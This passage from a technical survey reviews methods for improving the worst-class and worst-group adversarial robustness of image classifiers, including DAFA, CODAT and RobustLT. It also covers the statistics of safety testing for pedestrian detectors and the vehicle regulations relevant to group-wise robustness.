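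Two methods from 2023 developed these ideas. Class-wise calibrated adversarial training (CFA) sets each class's attack size according to that class's robust accuracy on held-out images, and also adjusts how strongly the loss penalises changes under attack. It trains the network from scratch, whereas FRL corrects an existing one. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) uses the objective at the start of this section, with object classes as the groups, and updates the class weights with the multiplication rule.

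### Taking weight from similar classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that a class's difficulty depends on which other classes are in the dataset. They trained one network to tell cats from four other kinds of animal, and another to tell cats from four kinds of non-animal object. The cat images were the same in both tests, but cats were the hardest class among the animals and the easiest among the objects. Across CIFAR-10, classes that were close to the others on average tended to have low robust accuracy. The spread of images within a class showed no such relationship, although Xu and colleagues had used spread to define the hard class in their calculation.

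If the problem is that the network confuses cats with dogs, reducing the weight of cars will not help much. Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA) therefore takes weight mainly from the classes most similar to the hard one. It first trains the network normally for 70 passes through the data and records the average probability that the network gives to each label. Every class starts with a weight of 1. For each pair, DAFA then moves this amount of weight from the easier class to the harder one:

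λ × (probability that the harder class gets the easier label) × (probability that the easier class gets its own label),

where λ controls the size of the changes. Suppose the network gives the following average probabilities, and λ is 1.

| Images | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Car" | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| Dogs | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Cars | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

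The method moves 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 of weight from dogs to cats, but only 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 from cars to each of the other two classes. Dogs therefore end up with less weight than cars, although the network recognises dogs much less reliably. The drawback is that the method protects the worst class partly by reducing protection for neighbouring classes, which may be weak themselves.

DAFA multiplies both the loss on unaltered images and the size of the training attack by the class's weight. If the usual attack changes each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the attack in the example changes pixels by up to 10.5 levels in cat images and 6.2 in dog images.

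Most of DAFA's improvement comes from weighting the loss. On CIFAR-10, weighting only the loss raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 28.1%, changing only the attack size raised it to 23.6%, and doing both raised it to 30.5%. Extra weight failed in the deer experiment, but there Xu and colleagues put it on the deer's boundary error, whereas DAFA puts it on the classification of unaltered images. Lee and colleagues also found that weighting the worst class more heavily in the part of the loss that penalises changes under attack lowered accuracy without making the class more robust.

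### The methods on the same images

Lee and colleagues compared five methods on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network and strong attack (adaptive auto attack) for each. All five build on TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that adds the loss on each unaltered image to a penalty for how much the output changes under attack. The table also includes balance adversarial training (BAT), another method from 2023. The figures are averages over three training runs.

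| Method | Accuracy without attack, average | Accuracy without attack, worst class | Robust accuracy, average | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL (2021) | 83.0% | 71.9% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA (2023) | 79.8% | 65.2% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| BAT (2023) | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT (2023) | 81.0% | 70.6% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA (2024) | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

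FRL, WAT and DAFA raised accuracy on attacked images from the worst class but lowered average accuracy across all classes. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes. If the same class remained the worst, DAFA correctly classified about 92 more attacked images from that class and 167 fewer from the other nine combined. The figures were 72 more and 422 fewer for WAT, and 45 more and 557 fewer for FRL.

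CFA improved both figures, but part of the improvement may come from averaging the network's parameters over the course of training. This step is unrelated to classes, and the other methods in the table do not use it. When Lee and colleagues added parameter averaging to DAFA, its average robust accuracy was comparable to CFA's and its worst-class accuracy was significantly higher.

BAT had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, both on average and for the worst class, but the lowest worst-class accuracy under attack. Accuracy on unaltered images can therefore be a misleading measure of protection.

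The improvements are smaller on harder datasets. On STL-10, which has ten classes and less labelled training data, DAFA raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 7.7% to 10.7%, while the other methods left it almost unchanged or lowered it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with only 100 test images each, DAFA raised it from 1.3% to 2.3%, a gain equivalent to one image.

Even on CIFAR-10, the best method in the table has a robust error of about 70% on the worst class. DAFA's developers ran the comparison themselves, although they used the original code for the other methods.

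### Weights within a limit: the 2025 class-optimal method

The methods in the table are now dated, and later work has concentrated on how to choose the weights. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) objects that the earlier methods rely on rules of thumb and update the weights separately from the network. It instead proposes class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), which Shah and colleagues call CODA.

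CODAT limits how far the weights can move away from equality. With K classes, the weights have to satisfy

K · Σ (w_k − 1/K)² ≤ η,

where η is now the size of the limit rather than the step size. If R_k is the loss of class k under attack, R̄ the average over the classes and s their standard deviation, the weights that make the weighted loss as high as possible are

w_k = (1/K) · (1 + √η · (R_k − R̄) / s).

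The weighted loss then equals R̄ + √η · s, which the program can minimise directly without storing any weights. Minimising it trades off the average loss against the unevenness between classes, and a larger η penalises unevenness more.

For example, the robust errors that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 average 55.3%, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points. If these errors were used as the losses and η were 0.5, cats would get 22% of the weight and cars 0.5%. The values of η that worked in practice were below 1. With ten classes, this prevents any class from getting more than 40% of the weight, so CODAT does not minimise the worst class's loss alone. That is deliberate, because putting all the weight on one class can make training unstable and worsen results on new images.

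When η is large, the formula can produce negative weights. At η = 1, cars would get a weight of −3%, and training would reward the network for making mistakes on them. The simple formula for the weighted loss is exact only while every weight is at least zero.

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.8% to 32.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Average accuracy fell from 47.0% to 46.6% under attack and from 83.8% to 80.6% on unaltered images. WAT reached 30.9% for the worst class in the same test. With 1,000 test images per class, each worst-class figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so CODAT's lead over WAT may be due to chance. The comparison does not include CFA or DAFA, and its training setup and attack differ from those of Lee and colleagues, so it is unclear whether CODAT is better than DAFA.

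The choice of attack can also affect worst-class accuracy more than average accuracy. CFOL, another method that focuses on the worst class, had a worst-class accuracy of 32.3% under projected gradient descent but 22.1% under AutoAttack. Its average accuracy fell less, from 47.5% to 43.0%.

CODAT's results on CIFAR-100 are hard to interpret. The paper scores each method by comparing the relative change in worst-class accuracy with the relative change in average accuracy. CODAT scores 2.81 under AutoAttack, where 1 means no change, but its worst-class accuracy rose only from 1% to 2%, which is again a difference of one test image. The losses that guide training are also noisy, because a batch of 128 images contains 1.3 images per class on average, and a given class is missing from about 28% of batches.

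Other recent methods limit the weights differently or change the objective. Shah and colleagues list a 2025 method that penalises a measure of the overall size of the confusion matrix under attack. This matrix records how often the network mistakes each class for each of the others.

### Rare groups in long-tailed data

CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so these experiments don't show what happens when the vulnerable group is also rare. Road data are usually long-tailed, meaning a few common classes or conditions supply most of the images. An attacker doesn't have to choose targets in the same proportions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Taming the Long Tail* and propose stronger training attacks for rarer classes.

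Their method, RobustLT, sets the attack size for class y to

ε_y = ε · [ (1 − α) + α · r_y / r̄ ], with r_y = √(ln K_y).

K_y is the number of images in the most common class divided by the number in class y, and r̄ is the average of r_y over all training images. A larger α increases the differences in attack size between classes, but the average stays at ε. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, each smaller than the one before by a constant factor, and the largest is 50 times the size of the smallest. With ε = 8 and α = 0.5, the training attacks change pixels by up to 4 levels in the most common class and 16 in the rarest. RobustLT also increases the attack size gradually from zero at the start of training.

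A second approach corrects the loss. Balanced softmax adds a bonus to the scores of common classes during training, in line with their frequency, and removes it when the network is in use. The network has to learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate, which counteracts its tendency to choose common ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has ten times as many training images as the rarest. The table gives average robust accuracy over the 80 rarest of the 100 classes. The second column combines balanced softmax with additional image augmentation, so it does not show the effect of either one alone.

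| Method for choosing attacks or weights | Adversarial training | With balanced softmax and augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| CFA | 15.4% | 21.4% |
| DAFA | 15.2% | 22.1% |
| RobustLT | 16.3% | 23.3% |

Balanced softmax and augmentation together added 5.5 points to plain adversarial training, more than any method for choosing attacks or weights did. RobustLT beat the best alternative by about 0.9 points with either kind of training. Its benefit was smaller on a smaller network, and setting α too high reduced robustness.

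These are averages over four fifths of the classes, so they do not show how the worst class did. An average of 23% over 80 classes could include classes on which the attack always succeeds. The attack was 20-step projected gradient descent, and Zhang and colleagues also report improvements under AutoAttack.

### Does fairness make a model easier to attack?

As Cresswell reports, making a model fairer can shrink its margins. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this for models that have to make errors at about the same rate in every group when nobody attacks them. One way to train such a model is to minimise

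L(D) + λ · Σ |L(D_a) − L(D)|,

where L(D) is the average loss on all the data, L(D_a) is the loss on group a, and λ sets the penalty for differences.

The proof covers a case much like the earlier calculation, with an easy and a hard class that are also the two groups. Equalising their errors on unaltered inputs requires moving the threshold towards the easy class, where the data are tightly packed, so many inputs then lie close to the threshold. Under the paper's conditions, this threshold gives the smallest average margin of any threshold between the class centres, and its average robust error is at least as high as that of ordinary training.

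The result depends on which errors the training equalises. With the same values as before, which put the centres of the classes at −2 and 2, the formulas give:

| Goal of the threshold | Threshold | Easy class, unaltered | Hard class, unaltered | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error without an attack | −0.67 | 9% | 9% | 37% | 20% | 29% |
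| Lowest worst-group error under attack | −0.33 | 5% | 12% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Lowest average error under attack | 0.24 | 1% | 19% | 11% | 35% | 23% |

The first row shows the effect that Tran and colleagues describe. Equal accuracy without an attack leads to the highest average and worst-group robust errors, and the easy class becomes the vulnerable one. The second row is the goal of group-weighted adversarial training. Its average robust error is 2 points higher than the third row's, but its worst-group robust error is 10 points lower.

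Tran and colleagues prove that a model cannot have both equal accuracy across groups on unaltered inputs and the lowest average robust error. Their proof does not address the lowest worst-group robust error, so their warning may not apply to training that aims for it. The warning does apply to group DRO without attacks, because they also analyse methods that minimise the largest group loss on unaltered data. An engineer who equalises a detector's miss rates for children and adults on unaltered images should therefore check both groups again under attack.

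Cresswell also warns that increasing the influence of an underrepresented group can make that group more susceptible to attack. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, four of the five methods raised the worst class's robust accuracy, so extra weight does not have to make a group more vulnerable when the training includes attacks. Under the fifth method, BAT, the worst class became more vulnerable, but the comparison does not show why.

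The proof covers a single threshold and groups that are identical to the classes, so it does not directly describe two groups of people with the same correct label. Tran and colleagues report the same conflict in neural networks on several image tasks, including predicting people's ages from photographs of their faces. In the example they show, the same attack changed the fair model's answers but not the ordinary model's. They propose a training method to balance accuracy, fairness and robustness.

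### From object classes to people on the road

The experiments described here test FRL, CFA, WAT, DAFA, CODAT and RobustLT on classifying whole images, many of them only 32 pixels wide. The groups are object classes, and the attacks make small changes to every pixel. None of the experiments uses a pedestrian detector, printed patches, video or groups of people.

Loss weights are the easiest control to transfer. The data only has to mark which pedestrians are children for the training program to give more weight to the detector's loss on them, even though children and adults have the same class label.

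DAFA's similarity weights do not transfer in this way because they depend on how often the network mistakes one group for another. A detector that labels everyone "pedestrian" cannot mistake a child for an adult, and its important error is failing to detect a person at all. An engineer could measure how often the detector confuses children with the background, but the background is not a group from which some protection can be shifted to children.

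Attack size can vary between groups of people, but RobustLT's formula for setting it would have to change, because it works with many classes whose sizes decrease gradually. With only two groups, and children making up 2% of the people, even α = 0.1 would give children a training attack of 47 brightness levels, compared with 7 for adults. For patches, the nearest equivalent would be to train with larger patches on the weaker group, which these experiments do not test.

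In *FairSAM*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested group weights on people, but with natural corruption such as noise, blur, snow and fog instead of attacks. They trained networks on face photographs from CelebA and FairFace, grouped by age or gender. Their method gives each group the same total weight, whatever its size, and combines the weights with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its parameters change slightly. This differs from adversarial training, which changes the images.

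Dai and colleagues report that their method gives better accuracy and smaller differences between groups than the methods they compared it with. They measure how much each group's accuracy drops from clean training images to corrupted test images, then take the difference between the groups. This drop therefore includes any accuracy the network would lose on new images even if they were clean. A small group whose training images the network has memorised could show a large drop without being more sensitive to corruption.

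## Choosing the groups and testing whether they are protected

Group-weighted adversarial training and the boosting algorithm of Ahmadi and colleagues both start from a list of groups. The simpler approach of protecting every possible group at once, including those nobody has thought of, amounts to lowering the average error when the model is either right or wrong on each input.

### Why somebody has to name the groups

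If a model's average error is e, its error on the worst subset containing a share p of the inputs is min(1, e/p), no matter which inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose we compare three hypothetical models on a test set of 10,000 images, 200 of which show children.

| Model | Errors on children | Errors on adults | Average error | Error on the worst 2% of images | Error on children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
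| A | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 2 | 98 | 1.0% | 50% | 1% |
| C | 3 | 117 | 1.2% | 60% | 1.5% |

Model A is as good as B and better than C when judged by the worst 2% of images, but it fails on half of the children. This failure appears only in the last column, which requires somebody to name children as a group.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that empirical risk minimization (ERM) achieves the lowest possible CVaR when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Robust loss is also either 0 or 1, so the result also applies to attacks, with the average robust error in place of the average error.

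CVaR can also fail to distinguish between models. As *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) explains, if every model has an average error above the chosen share, they all have a CVaR of 100%. Error rates under attack are often that high. The adversarially trained network that Xu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 55% of attacked images, so its error on the worst half is 100%.

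Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) reach a similar conclusion in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They study training against an imagined adversary who can change how much each example counts, within a limit, but cannot alter the images. They prove that one model has a lower error than another under the worst weighting exactly when it has a lower average error, as long as the first model's worst-case error is below 100%. This is because the adversary can pick out the misclassified examples individually.

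Their remedy is to let the user name groups and make the adversary change the weight of a whole group at once. They tested this with simple linear models. In the table, the shifted error is the error after an adversary has moved weight between the named groups, within a fixed limit. Each cell gives the results for ERM, reweighting single examples and reweighting groups, in that order.

| Dataset and groups | Average error | Shifted error |
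|---|---|---|
| Adult, by class | 15.3%, 15.4%, 18.7% | 30.4%, 30.4%, 19.1% |
| Letter, by class | 14.3%, 15.2%, 19.3% | 36.6%, 34.7%, 22.5% |
| Satimage, by class | 25.2%, 30.8%, 32.2% | 39.5%, 47.9%, 39.6% |
| Satimage, by subcategory | 36.4%, 44.2%, 40.7% | 62.1%, 66.2%, 50.5% |

Reweighting single examples rarely helped, and on Satimage it raised both the average and the shifted error. Reweighting groups lowered the shifted error in three of these four cases but raised the average error by 3 to 5 points. In the fourth case, it raised the average error by 7 points without lowering the shifted error.

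### Continuous losses and random choices

With a continuous loss, CVaR and the average can rank models differently. Suppose two detectors take 0.2 seconds on average to find a pedestrian. One always takes 0.2 seconds, while the other finds 98% of pedestrians immediately and the rest after 10 seconds. CVaR over the slowest 2% is 0.2 seconds for the first detector and 10 seconds for the second, so it distinguishes the dangerous detector without group labels.

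Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) developed a training procedure for such cases in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. The procedure controls the worst loss over all subpopulations of a given size. They tested it on tasks including predicting wine quality.

The training losses of classifiers are continuous too, but a lower loss on the worst examples need not mean fewer errors. Suppose two models each choose between two labels for ten images. The first gives the correct label a probability of 90% on eight images and 5% on the other two. The second gives it 45% on all ten. With the usual logarithmic loss, the average over the worst two images is 3.0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second. The second model therefore has the lower CVaR, although it gets all ten images wrong and the first gets only two wrong.

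Hu, Niu and colleagues prove more generally that, for models with a single numerical output, any solution that training reaches by reweighting single examples is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to examples with large losses. Mislabelled images tend to have large losses, so training that reweights single examples can be very sensitive to them.

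When group labels are missing, CVaR still gives a valid upper bound on each group's average loss. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses the fact that if every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the worst share α of examples. For models A and B above, this bounds the error on children at 50%, which is exact for A but far above B's actual error of 1%.

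Picking a model at random is another way to avoid the equivalence. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five correct on every input. A system that picks one of them at random has a 20% chance of error on its worst inputs, whereas a single model with the same accuracy gets every input in its worst tenth wrong. A majority vote would do even better in this example, because it would never be wrong.

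### Six ways to choose groups

Each way of choosing groups leaves gaps that an attacker can use.

| Groups | Data needed | What they miss | Where an attack can still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or skin tone | Labels from annotators or volunteers | People too small or hidden to label | People with an unlabelled trait, such as wheelchair users |
| Object classes | Labels that most datasets already contain | Differences within a class | Children, who share the class "pedestrian" with adults |
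| Regimes | Time, weather and place of each recording | Brief changes, such as a second of glare | Dusk, if the only regimes are day and night |
| Sliding windows of frames | Frame times and a record of each object | Which frames affect braking | Runs of misses shorter than the window |
| Distance before the braking point | Speed, deceleration and distance to the object | Objects that first appear too close to stop for | Speeds or road surfaces outside the test |
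| Groups discovered from errors | Errors on one set of images and a second set to confirm them | Weaknesses the tested attack did not expose | Inputs vulnerable to a different attack |

If the tester accepts up to 50% errors in any window of 60 frames, an attacker can hide a pedestrian for 30 frames in a row, or one second at 30 frames per second. Testing several window lengths catches such failures. The windows also have to overlap, because a 30-frame failure that straddles two adjacent 30-frame windows could show up as only 50% errors in each.

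Groups based on distance should use the distance left before the car has to brake, because the braking point depends on speed and road surface. To define regimes, Hu, Niu and colleagues suggest grouping data by when and where it was collected, because examples from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together.

Testing each group separately can also miss failures where groups overlap. Suppose a test set contains 100 children and 100 people at night, and ten people are in both groups. If a model fails only on those ten, its error is 10% for each group but 100% for children at night. A tester therefore has to define children at night as a group too. With two age groups, two genders, two skin-tone groups, four weather conditions and five distance ranges, there are 160 combinations that specify all five attributes. Including broader groups, such as all children in fog,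 raises the number to 810.

### Missing, wrong and sensitive labels

People without a label should form a group of their own, because they are often the hardest to see. In the YOLO11 test on FACET, leaving out people without a skin-tone label made recall look higher.

Wrong group labels can hide a high miss rate in a small group. Suppose a detector misses 50% of 200 children and 10% of 9,800 adults, and annotators give the wrong age label to 5% of each. The group labelled "children" then contains 190 children and 490 adults, and its measured miss rate is only 21%. A second annotator should therefore check the labels of a small group, especially when most of the people in it could be mislabelled members of a much larger group.

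Age, race and disability are sensitive information, and a manufacturer may not want to record them for passers-by. For testing, the manufacturer needs this information only for the people in the test set, who can be volunteers. A child-sized dummy at a known distance requires no personal data, although it is better for testing size than skin tone or movement.

An engineer can also look for groups in the errors. If many of the missed pedestrians stand next to parked vans, for instance, the engineer can define pedestrians next to parked vans as a group and measure its error on new images. The images must be new because a group chosen for its errors will always show a high error on the original ones.

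*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) proposes a method that learns hidden groups from the data during training. Its tests on real data still use named combinations of traits. The learned groups may not match these combinations, so they can add to a list of named groups but can't replace it.

### Thirty attacks without a failure

Suppose a tester attacks a system 30 times on members of one group, and the system never fails. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate under this attack is still about 9.5%, because a system with that failure rate would get through all 30 trials 5% of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). After n trials without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

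| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues ran ten simulated approaches for each attack and speed, so even if none of the ten runs at one speed had a violation, the true violation rate at that speed could still be 26%. The true uncertainty is larger, because all ten runs used detection rates from the same filmed signs.

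### The worst group can be bad luck

Shen and colleagues used 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting in their stop-sign tests. If a tester ran 30 trials in each of 45 such groups, and the true failure rate were 10% in all of them, the worst group would show about seven failures on average, or 24%. There would also be an 86% chance that at least one group showed no failures. With 300 trials per group, the worst would still appear to fail about 14% of the time.

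The simplest remedy is to pick the apparent worst group from the first round of trials, then measure its failure rate in new trials.

A tester who wants to be 95% confident about all 45 groups at once can also widen each group's bound. Splitting the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally gives each group a risk of 1 in 900. After 30 trials without a failure, the bound for each group is then 20% instead of 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 677 trials without a failure in every group, compared with 299 when testing only one group. The number of trials per group grows slowly as groups are added, but the total grows quickly unless the groups overlap and can share trials.

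### Frames from one drive are not separate trials

Large samples look easy to collect because a drive can produce thousands of frames. Suppose a car passes 20 pedestrians and records 60 frames of each. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all 1,200 frames, treating every frame as a separate trial gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the miss rate.

But frames of the same pedestrian tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,200 frames count as about 39 independent frames, and the bound rises to about 7%. With ρ = 1, where all frames of a pedestrian succeed or fail together, the 1,200 frames count as only 20, and the bound is 14%.

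In driving tests, it is usually better to treat each approach as one trial and record whether the car braked in time. But if the tester uses the same patch on all 30 approaches, the result applies to that patch and is only weak evidence about other patches. Thirty approaches to the same child-sized dummy likewise test only one body shape and one set of clothes.

### What an attack can prove

These bounds also depend on the strength of the attack, because the measured robust error is only a lower bound on the true one. The measured worst group may not be the true worst group. Suppose a tester's attack succeeds on 60% of children and 40% of adults, while a better attack would succeed on 65% and 80%. The tester would conclude that children are the more vulnerable group, although adults are.

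GF-Score, the attack-free measure by Shah and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem. Its score for each image is

g(x) = √(π/2) · max(c_correct − c_other, 0),

where c_correct is the model's confidence in the correct class and c_other its highest confidence in any other class. If these are 70% and 30%, the score is 0.50. Shah and colleagues treat this as a certified lower bound on the image's margin, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A class's score is the average over its images.

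They then use four measures to compare the classes:

- The robustness disparity index is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 if all classes have the same score and rises towards 1 as the scores become more unequal.
- Worst-case class robustness is the lowest class score.
- The fairness-penalised score is the average class score minus half of the disparity index.

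The results for four of the 17 CIFAR-10 models show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Model | Average | Disparity index | Gini coefficient | Worst class | Fairness-penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 | 0.271 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

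Wu2020 has the smallest disparity index of all 17 models, and Augustin2020 has the largest. But Augustin2020's worst class, cats, scores 0.218, higher than the 0.158 of Wu2020's best class. Someone who wants to protect the worst class should therefore look at that class's score rather than the disparity index.

Two of the five ImageNet models have a worst-class score of 0.000. A misclassified image scores zero, so these models must misclassify nearly every image in that class even without an attack. The score therefore mixes ordinary errors with vulnerability to attack.

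Shah and colleagues also calculate how much chance could affect the scores. With ten classes and 1,000 images in each, all the class scores are within 0.069 of their true values with 95% confidence. The margin for the disparity index is twice as large, about 0.14, which exceeds Wu2020's index of 0.111. The calculation is deliberately cautious, so the real error is probably smaller.

A more serious doubt is whether the score is a guarantee. It depends on a setting called the temperature, which makes a model's confidences more or less extreme without changing its top-ranked class. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the average score of every ImageNet model, in one case from 0.28 to 0.58, although the true margins did not change. If the temperature were lowered further, the scores of almost all correctly classified images would approach the maximum of 1.25, however easy the images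 were to attack. A model's confidence on one image does not show how quickly that confidence falls when the image is slightly changed, so a guarantee also needs a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

Shah and colleagues choose the temperature that makes the score's ranking of models agree best with the models' accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the correlation with RobustBench's ranking under attack from 0.66 to 0.87. The score may therefore be useful for quickly comparing models or classes, but a tester should still attack the lowest-scoring classes and some of the others.

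### Vehicle rules and standards

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, identical rules passed in two votes under two international agreements, and an official expects them to take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists one of the two sets of rules as UN Regulation 185.

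Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and monitor them after sale. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, along with a documented safety case. None of these accounts mentions robustness results by group. An average comparison with human drivers could hide poor results for one group, since a car might do better than a person overall but worse with children at night.

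In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the draft rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer could therefore include worst-group robust error in its safety case. More detailed advice on evidence was still in draft, with a revised version due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Monitoring after sale is a weaker check, because attacks on a small group may be too rare to show up.

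Other rules and standards tend to separate attacks from ordinary failures. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks but sets no limits on a detector's error rate. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault or an attack, such as a camera system that works poorly at night. Worst-group robust error involves both attacks and ordinary failures, so a manufacturer that assigns them to separate teams may never measure it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles more broadly.

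The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. This requirement covers accuracy rather than resistance to attack, and it is debatable whether a pedestrian in front of a car counts as someone on whom the system is used. It also does not apply directly to vehicles under EU type-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for those vehicles.
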